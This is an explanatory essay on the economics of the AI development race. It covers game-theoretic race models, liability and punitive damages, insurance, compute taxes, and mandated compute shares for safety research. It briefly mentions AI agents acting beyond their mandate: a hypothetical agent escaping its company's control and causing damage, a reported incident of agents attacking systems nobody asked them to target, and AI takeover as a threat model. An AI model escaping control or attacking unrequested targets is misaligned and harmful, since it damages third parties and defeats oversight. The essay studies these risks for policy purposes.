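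Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race between speed and safety in which firms have a budget and lose by delaying. The previous model has neither feature, so this one is closer to an AI company's choice about how to use its chips. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. A planner choosing for all the firms would take into account the danger that each firm's haste creates for the others. The difference between the planner's choice and the firms' choices may shrink if firms merge, if they can commit themselves to caution, or if a cautious public project enters the race.

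Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) why firms in a crowded market race even when they can expect racing to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the model. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two firms 150, while a success brings the winner 100. A firm that builds AGI alone can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so it would rather nobody built it. But if its rival is going ahead, the firm joins, because staying out gives −75, while joining and winning half the time gives −50.

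At these odds, neither firm wants to race if it is sure that the other won't, so a promise that both could verify would be enough to stop them. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent instead, a firm that builds AGI alone can expect to gain 25, and a firm whose rival races does better by racing too. So both race, and each can expect to lose 10, although neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off.

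Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how dangerous the participants think AGI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual argument that someone else will build AGI anyway and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

### How large the effect of racing could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster companies go when they compete. In the model, slowing down gives safety research more time, so each month of delay lowers the cumulative danger by some amount *V*. A company keeps slowing down as long as *V* is above a hurdle that reflects what a month of delay costs it. *N* racing companies stop slowing down when

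*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. If one common rule set the pace for all the companies so as to maximize their joint value, they would stop at *V* = *r*.

The first term is *Nr* because each company counts only its own share, an *N*th, of the losses from the danger it adds, but gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier. The second term is the value of taking the prize from another company, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. With three companies and Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month for racers and 0.25 percent under the common rule. Racing companies therefore turn down months of delay that would greatly improve safety.

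| Arrangement in Gan's model | Months of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capability research. The results therefore show how strong the competitive motive would have to be to produce such a race, and the difference between 75 and 6 percent is not a forecast.

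They also depend on how one divides the blame between two motives: winning the prize for speed and ignoring some of the danger from one's own research. These motives multiply each other, so removing either one greatly lowers the risk. Removing the prize lowers it from 75 to 12 percent, which can make the prize look responsible for nearly all of it. But the risk would also fall, to 33 percent, if each company counted all the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize.

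Gan's common rule also differs from the planner's choice, because it maximizes the companies' joint value and leaves out the benefit to customers and the losses of everyone outside the industry. Three companies that agreed on a pace would stop endangering one another, but they would still have no reason to count the $330 billion in the earlier example.

Letting the companies copy one another is one way to close the gap between them. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Copying thus weakens the motive to race, but it also weakens the motive to pay for safety research. In practice, companies keep some findings private and publish others late, and foreign rivals could also read the published findings.

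Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's release. Rushing becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

### Whether self-interest would restrain the companies

People often reply that those who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe too. This does give them a motive to fund risk reduction, but it may not add much to the budget. In the illustrative example, 100 executives who each valued their own lives at $1 billion would together gain $10 million from the research, so its benefit to the company's insiders would still be far below $1 billion. Executives may also believe that their rivals are more careless than they are, in which case wanting to survive gives them a reason to win the race.

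The race models already include a version of this motive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, every firm gets a payoff of zero in a disaster, yet the firms still cut their precautions. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hits winners and losers alike, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares racing with waiting, and the developers race however large the catastrophe is.

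The expected loss from a catastrophe drops out of a company's decision completely only if the danger is the same whether or not the company holds back. Restraint gains the company almost nothing if someone else would soon build an equally dangerous model, but the company has a selfish reason to hold back if doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. In Gan's model, each of three companies still takes into account a third of the danger it adds.

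*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) gives this reply its best support. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge progresses at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without government intervention.

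The hazard may have to be high before firms choose restraint. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced and by 2 percent if they advanced only as fast as safety, with *g* equal to 0.5. Racing together is then more profitable than pacing together unless it creates an effective hazard of at least 2 percent a year. At 1.9 percent, the firms would race despite facing about a 44 percent chance of disaster over 30 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses as well as their own profits. Executives who fear for their own lives could therefore lower the hazard at which firms stop racing, but they would have to value much more than their own survival to bring it near the level a planner would choose.

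Others argue that the leading companies are becoming so large that they would bear much of the loss themselves. Size does help, since with only one company, Gan's hurdle for racers falls to *r*, the same as under the common rule. But in the illustrative example, a company whose owners had $10 trillion at stake would only just break even on the $1 billion of research, while Americans would still gain $330 billion. Owners also have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested, however much the company harms others.

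The remaining reply is that a company with a large head start can afford to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues support this for the case in which all teams know one another's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with precautions *s*, the second team would have to cut its own to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is safe from a challenge as long as the second option is at least as good, so it can choose precautions of up to

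*s* = Δ/*e*.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. But leads are often small. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, know both results, and would each hate to lose (an enmity of 1), the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. It is 50 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to skimp on precautions.

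A company's advantage also shrinks as it uses up its lead. In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Spending the whole year on caution would give up that advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower races throughout. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest models, since a company could then build a large lead before its rival could respond.

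## The view that putting a price on the risk would suffice

Companies racing to build AI endanger other people partly because they don't have to pay for it. One remedy is to keep the market but make them pay. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm outsiders, and economists call a charge equal to the harm a Pigouvian tax. Courts can have a similar effect by awarding damages, and insurers by charging premiums. If the payment matches the harm, the company's profits will reflect the effects on outsiders that a planner would count (*E* above). The company then has a reason to move chip-hours into safety research without an official having to work out how many.

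In the previous section's example, $1 billion of research would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. That reduction was worth $330 billion to Americans but only $100 million to the company's owners. If the company owed $10 million for every American killed, the research would cut its expected bill by $330 billion, and funding it would be an easy decision. But the full bill would be $3,300 trillion, far more than the owners' $1 trillion stake.

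### Liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Both rules make safety research more profitable, because preventing accidents saves the company money. Liability works best when the harm is frequent enough for courts to handle and small enough for the company to pay, as when an AI agent deletes another firm's records. The company also knows its own models better than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

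Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) for relying mainly on tort law, which lets people sue for harm. The paper replies to three authors who would use tort law mostly to fill gaps until regulators write rules.

The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 as if it cost $30,000. Suppose a company spends *x* on safety, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that costs ℓ. A planner would choose *x* to minimize

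*x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ,

whereas a company that owns only *y*, which is less than ℓ, minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

Suppose an AI accident would cost $10 trillion and has a 2 percent chance of happening this year if the company does nothing, and each $1 billion of safety research halves the remaining chance. The planner would spend $7.1 billion, which brings the chance down to about 1 in 7,000. A company with $1 trillion to lose would spend $3.8 billion, leaving a chance of about 1 in 700. A company with less than $72 billion to lose would spend nothing.

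Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces this problem, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability. In the example, any company with at least $3.7 trillion would spend the full $7.1 billion. A company with $1 trillion would still find it cheaper to be negligent. The rule also requires courts to know how much care is enough, which is hard to judge when the technology changes every few months. And a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has little reason to ask whether it should build the model at all.

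Shavell also considers making parent companies or shareholders pay. This helps if they have money of their own and can control what the company does. Another option is to threaten the people responsible with prison.

Liability would not help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and it can fail well before that point. In an essay in Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts the company that made it. Once damages are certain to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. In the $1 billion research example, the catastrophe already destroys the company, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the owners no additional reason to prevent it.

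### Punitive damages for near misses

To get around this, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a form of punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victims lost. After a smaller accident, a court would add them to charge the company for the catastrophe its conduct could have caused.

For example, an agent might escape a company's control and do $100 million of damage before someone stops it. If incidents like this have a 1-in-100,000 chance of turning into a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $1 billion per incident. A court would therefore award $100 million to the victims and add $1 billion in punitive damages. The company can pay this sum, and it can avoid future payments by preventing such incidents.

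The proposal depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. If a catastrophe is likely to come without any near misses, courts will have no earlier case in which to charge for the risk. Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, so courts would need to impose the heaviest damages where the same precautions prevent both. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. In the example, lowering that estimate to one in a million would reduce the punitive damages from $1 billion to $100 million.

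Legislators can also weaken liability. In April 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) described SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm. It would protect developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that had published the reports could therefore avoid paying for harm caused by ordinary carelessness. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

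Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties that depend on a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations. A regulator could impose such penalties before any accident. But the penalties put a price on breaking rules, so someone must first write rules that address the danger.

### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them until they take precautions. Insurance also helps with the judgment-proof problem, because a company may be able to afford the premium even if it could never afford the loss. In the $10 trillion example, a company that spent as much on safety as the planner wants would face expected damages of about $1.4 billion a year, which would also be the fair premium.

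A company with $1 trillion would probably not buy this insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid. Weil would therefore require companies to buy insurance, and more of it as models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

Insurers might even fund safety work that resembles a public good. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors. The homeowner gains nothing from protecting them, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI companies would gain if they all adopted a safety method that one of them discovered.

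All this requires insurers to see how careful their customers are. If they can't, Shavell's model predicts that a fully insured company will take no care, because its premium stays the same whatever it does. In the example, the chance of an accident would remain at 2 percent and a fair premium would be $200 billion. An insurer with access to a company's logs could count the chip-hours spent on safety research, but would find it much harder to tell whether the research had made a catastrophe less likely. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of activities they should be allowed to pursue.

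So far, AI companies have struggled to buy much insurance. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Dey (2025), though one person familiar with the matter said the true figure was much lower. The people interviewed agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits against the company. Even $300 million would cover only 0.003 percent of a $10 trillion loss. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money in its own insurance vehicle, but a company that insures itself has no outside insurer to check its precautions.

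Insurers are also limiting what they cover for ordinary businesses that use AI:

- Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition that takes in any machine-learning model able to create text, images, audio, video or code.
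- The widest of the three exclusions described by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies.
- AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes a Berkley exclusion that the insurer itself labels "absolute".

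Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November 2026 these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But two months earlier, Rosanes (2026) had found in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. Businesses without cover have more reason to choose reliable AI agents, but this does little for people outside the transaction.

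Insurers are cautious because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that losses could be enormous, according to EconoFact. The lack of data may become less of a problem with time. Insurers had similar trouble pricing cyber risk and largely adapted, as Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) points out. But catastrophic risk doesn't give them a steady stream of claims to learn from, as cyber risk did.

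The second problem is harder to solve, because an insurer is judgment-proof too. Its owners can't lose more than its capital, so they have little reason to charge for losses beyond that. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic describes possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026) and warns that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

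### How nuclear power's liability cap works

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance when it began to build nuclear reactors. In the 1950s, private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover per reactor, and companies hesitated to build plants that could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Congress later replaced the government's part with a pool funded by the industry.

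Operators now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, they must all contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they own, wherever the accident happened. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what further help the victims receive.

If an accident did $100 billion of damage to the public, the industry would therefore pay only 16 percent of it. An operator with a single reactor would pay about $160 million into the pool even if the accident was its own fault, although it would also lose its plant. A cap affects incentives in the same way as a lack of assets, but it also applies to companies that could pay more. In the $10 trillion example, a company whose liability was capped at $16 billion would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety, unless the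 accident hurt it in other ways.

The pool also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because each has to help pay for the others' accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants, though fear of stricter regulation probably played a part as well. A similar pool could encourage AI companies to share safety methods. But the United States has never relied on liability alone to keep reactors safe. A federal commission licenses them and enforces detailed safety rules.

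### Taxes on compute or on danger

A government can collect a tax before any accident happens, so it can charge for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. Suppose a company uses 1 billion chip-hours a year for capability research, and this adds one in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost outsiders $50 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a Pigouvian tax would be $5 per chip-hour.

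Before the tax, the company divides its compute so that one more hour earns $6 in either research or inference. With a tax of $5 per hour, an hour of capability research must bring in $11 to be worth running. If the value of an additional hour of research halves whenever research hours quadruple, the company cuts its capability research to about 300 million hours. It can use the other 700 million to serve customers, or stop renting them. The tax gives it no reason to use them for safety research, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

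A tax on the danger itself would reward safety research. If the research halved the danger, the tax would fall to $2.50 per hour, and the company could profitably run about 500 million hours of capability research. With these numbers, halving the danger would be worth about $960 million a year, so the company would spend up to that much on the safety research. But the tax office would have to measure the danger before and after the research, which nobody can yet do reliably.

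Even the simpler tax requires someone to decide which hours count as capability research, and companies would have a reason to label as few hours as possible that way. A tax on every AI chip would avoid this problem, since chips are easier to count, but it would also make safety research more expensive, without making it more attractive relative to other uses. A tax on inference alone could encourage a company to shift chips from customers to capability research. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing inference when customers buy the output of AI models, but they intend the tax to deal with economic problems such as the erosion of governments' tax bases.

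### Discouraging danger and raising money

A tax on all chips makes more sense as a way to raise money. The economist Jones ends *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) by asking whether governments should tax these chips and use the revenue for safety research. Jones leaves this as a question for further study and does not recommend the tax. A 5 percent tax on the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 would have raised $280 million.

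A tax that does more to discourage dangerous research can raise less money. In the example above, the $5 tax on capability research raises about $1.5 billion. At $2.74 per hour, that would rent more than 500 million chip-hours for safety research, more than the company would still use for capability research. A $20 tax would cut capability research to about 50 million hours but raise only about $1.1 billion. A tax that stopped capability research altogether would raise nothing.

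Liability and compulsory insurance discourage risk-taking but don't fund safety research. Damages go to victims, and premiums go into insurers' reserves. A company may therefore respond to any of these prices by building less and leaving its safety budget unchanged. That can still make people safer by giving safety research more time, although in Gan's model it also prolongs people's exposure to danger from models already in use. But if a tax in one country leads a company to build less, rivals elsewhere who don't pay it may take its place.

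Revenue from a price on risk could fund research that no company would pay for, including methods that help every developer. The government would have to reserve the money for that purpose, and researchers outside the companies might need access to the latest models to test them. A price that discourages danger does so even if the government spends none of the revenue on safety.

### When developers and regulators disagree

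A price also depends on someone's estimate of the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. In their model, a developer can release an AI product to a limited number of people, learn how harmful it is, and then release it widely or withdraw it. The government returns any tax revenue to households, so the tax affects safety only by changing what the developer does.

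Charging the developer for harm after it happens leads to the best outcome if the developer and the regulator agree about the danger, but a developer that thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does will expect a smaller bill. Suppose a product would earn $2 billion but might do $1 trillion of damage. The regulator thinks the chance is 1 percent, so it expects $10 billion of harm and wants to stop the release. The developer thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, so it expects to pay $1 billion and goes ahead. This would happen even if the developer could pay the full $1 trillion, so it is a separate problem from the developer being judgment-proof.

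The regulator could instead charge $10 billion before the release, which would stop this product. But charging for expected harm does not fully correct how the developer tests its products. An optimistic developer expects a trial to go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it runs the trial on more people than the regulator would choose. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, and developers would then gain by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the economist Joshua Gans found that taxes charged in advance can achieve the best outcome, but his model leaves out this private disagreement.

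Their own solution is for the regulator to decide directly whether to allow a full release or require a limited trial first. After a trial, the regulator approves the product or has it withdrawn. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. But they evaluate every outcome in the model by the regulator's beliefs, so the model can't be used to estimate how much society would lose if the developer turned out to be right.

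Other proposals combine rules with prices. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome if testing is cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, both then at MIT, suggested that a tax on machine learning might work best alongside restrictions on its use in particular sectors, according to Quartz.

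In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, testing is useful because the developer can still withdraw a harmful product afterward. If the developer could never withdraw the product, testing would have no value, and the planner would either release it to everyone at once or not at all.

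## The view that rules must set the share of compute for safety

A price on risk works only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to charge for it. Some researchers therefore want governments to regulate something easier to count, such as the number of chip-hours a developer spends on safety research.

Economic theory gives this idea some support. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a regulator unsure of companies' costs should sometimes set a quantity instead of a price. If the regulator misjudges a tax, companies may do much less safety research than it expected, whereas if it misjudges a required share, they do the research but at a higher cost than it expected. The required share is therefore better if falling slightly short on safety would do great harm. But if a few more chip-hours of safety research make little difference, the tax is better by Weitzman's reasoning.

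### The main proposals

Gan notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of research compute is much less than a third of all compute. If a company used 55 percent of its compute for all research and the rest for customers, the rule would put about 18 percent of the total into safety.

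More detailed proposals followed in July 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, gives an example of a rule. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. They could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to nonprofits. The large share for customers would let companies keep earning money while they developed new models more slowly.

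The AI Futures Project would start the safety requirement at about 5 percent of compute and raise it to 25 percent once auditors had worked out how to apply it. The starting share would be low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities.

Dean and Larsen would set a maximum share of compute for capability research instead of a minimum for safety. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and a company could comply without adding any safety research.

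They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI models rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to regulate the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps build the next generation of models. He also cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that one or two extra years of work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

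Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and have access like employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In November he added an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It lists risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing.

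The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would prepare for such measures now but use them only if the danger becomes serious enough. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or researching safety and society's resilience. IFP argues that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such a rule, since those who expect slow progress don't expect companies to reach the threshold. The weakness of this plan is that the government might respond too late. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities keep growing exponentially, and a company might cross a threshold before anyone had measured it.

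The agreement the leading companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is much weaker than any of these proposals. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company could keep every promise in it while giving safety research 1 percent of its compute.

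### What a required share would do in Gan's model

Gan works out what a required share might achieve and what customers would give up. The model follows one company from the point at which AI can do all its software engineering to the point at which AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A regulator divides all the company's compute among capability research (a fraction *x*), safety research (*s*) and inference for customers (*i*). Gan assumes that without the regulator these shares would be 50, 5 and 45 percent.

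Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at the speed

*v* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

Here *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ measures how much the current model helps with research. Because speed depends on the square root of the research share, a company that halves that share still advances at 71 percent of the speed it would have had at the same date and capability. It also has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, which limits the total delay to about four months (22 months instead of 18).

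Safety research builds up knowledge. If *n* is the number of times this knowledge has halved the danger, then *n* grows each month by about

⅛ × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)].

When 5 percent of compute goes to safety research, researchers halve the danger every eight months. Half of that progress needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it already has in use. Tripling the safety share to 15 percent therefore speeds up progress by only 37 percent, and the danger halves about every six months.

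The hazard, or monthly chance of a catastrophe, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*] × 2⁻ⁿ.

The *h* term is the danger of having a model with capability *F* for a month, during which it has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The *k* term is the danger of moving to a more capable model. Slower development means more months of exposure at each level of capability, but the company still takes the same steps. Knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of a catastrophe is

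*P* = 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ.

At full speed, *H* is about 1.39 and *P* is 75 percent.

The regulator tries to minimize *P* without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months or reducing the value of customers' service by more than a set amount. Gan assumes that this value is proportional to the square root of the compute behind the service, so customers who lose 22 percent of their compute get about 11.5 percent less value from the service. If that loss is the limit, the regulator can lower the customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so no capability is delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

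The regulator can reduce the risk further at the same cost by requiring more of the safety research early, when most of the danger is still to come. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted from them early, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. In the best schedule that Gan found, more than a third of compute goes to safety research at the start. The share then falls in steps, returning to 5 percent when capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent.

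| Rule in Gan's model | Service value lost during development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, 5 percent for safety | None | 75% |
| Constant 14.8 percent for safety, taken from customers | 11.5% | 58% |
| Early safety research, taken from customers | 11.5% | 51% |
| Early safety research, taken from customers and capability research | 34.5% | 34% |
| The same with a larger budget | 69.1% | 21% |

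The last two rows assume that customers can use all the compute that capability research releases when development ends.

The model's risk figures are assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered its 75 percent figure "for the sake of example", along with a guess that strict regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan treated that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match it. The model therefore can't be evidence that safety research works fairly well, because Gan built that assumption into it.

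If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same kind of early safety research lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the rule removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard *H*. That proportion is more informative than either pair of percentages, but it also depends on the assumed productivity and on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant share with the same budget leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

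### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

The obvious source of extra compute for safety research is capability research, since slowing it also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger. In Gan's baseline, where safety already gets 14.8 percent of compute, moving one more percentage point to safety produces a 25 percent larger reduction in the hazard if the point is taken from capability research than if it is taken from customers.

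But slowing capability research also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company will no longer need for capability research once development ends. How much they lose by waiting for that compute depends on whether they could use it.

If customers could use all the chips freed when development ends, their share of compute would jump to 95 percent, and each month of delay would deprive them of a great deal of service. Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research would then lose them 68 percent more service than taking it from them directly, which is too large a loss for 25 percent more protection. If the company instead built the chips for training and they were poorly suited to serving customers, the customers' share would stay at 45 percent and delay would deprive them of little. Taking the point from capability research would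 then lose them 6 percent less service and still give 25 percent more protection. The two sources are equally good if customers could use 63.5 percent of compute after development ends.

This break-even point depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of total compute, it is the better source of compute for safety, however much customers could use, because each percentage point taken from a larger research share delays development less. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent. If it is above 64 percent, slowing capability research is better under the model than rationing customers further.

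A stricter rule also shifts more of the burden to capability research, because each additional loss of compute hurts customers more than the last. Once the regulator is willing to sacrifice about 30 percent of the value of service during development, it should start to slow capability research even if customers could use every chip.

If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, slowing down has a smaller advantage. Below about a sixth of the baseline productivity, the harm from extra months of exposure outweighs the benefit of what researchers learn in that time. Shifting a percentage point of compute to safety then reduces risk more if that compute would otherwise have served customers.

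Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to act. A constant limit on capability research adds most of its time while AI models are still fairly weak, which the AI Futures Project considers a drawback. It would prefer to slow down late, when the risk is higher and capable AI models can help with safety research. Gan's schedule puts safety research early because Gan's model assumes that this research stays equally productive throughout. The best schedule would give safety a rising share of compute relative to customers only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period. Advanced AI might well have that effect, since Gan's model assumes that it makes capability research ten times as fast. In that case, a rule that committed most of the safety compute to the first few months would waste some of it.

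### Telling safety research from capability research

Some work serves both safety and product development, so a company could report compute as safety research while using it to improve its products. The regulator also knows less about the work than the company does.

Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be a simple way to stop companies from relabeling their work. They reject it because companies would have no compute for safety or for giving the public access to their models. They would make exceptions for narrow kinds of safety work and product development, and drop these exceptions if they proved too hard to judge. They also ignore work that uses little compute. This saves the auditor from ruling on every small analysis, and a mistake about one would hardly change the total.

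A broad definition of capability research has its own drawback, because it can discourage work that also improves safety. Suppose a new training method makes models both more honest and better at writing code. If research on it counts toward a cap on capability compute, it leaves fewer hours for experiments that only improve coding, and a company has a reason to choose whichever is more profitable. Some of the most useful safety research may also improve capabilities in this way.

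The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgments by making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count toward the safety requirement. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay for the research and share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding what it was for.

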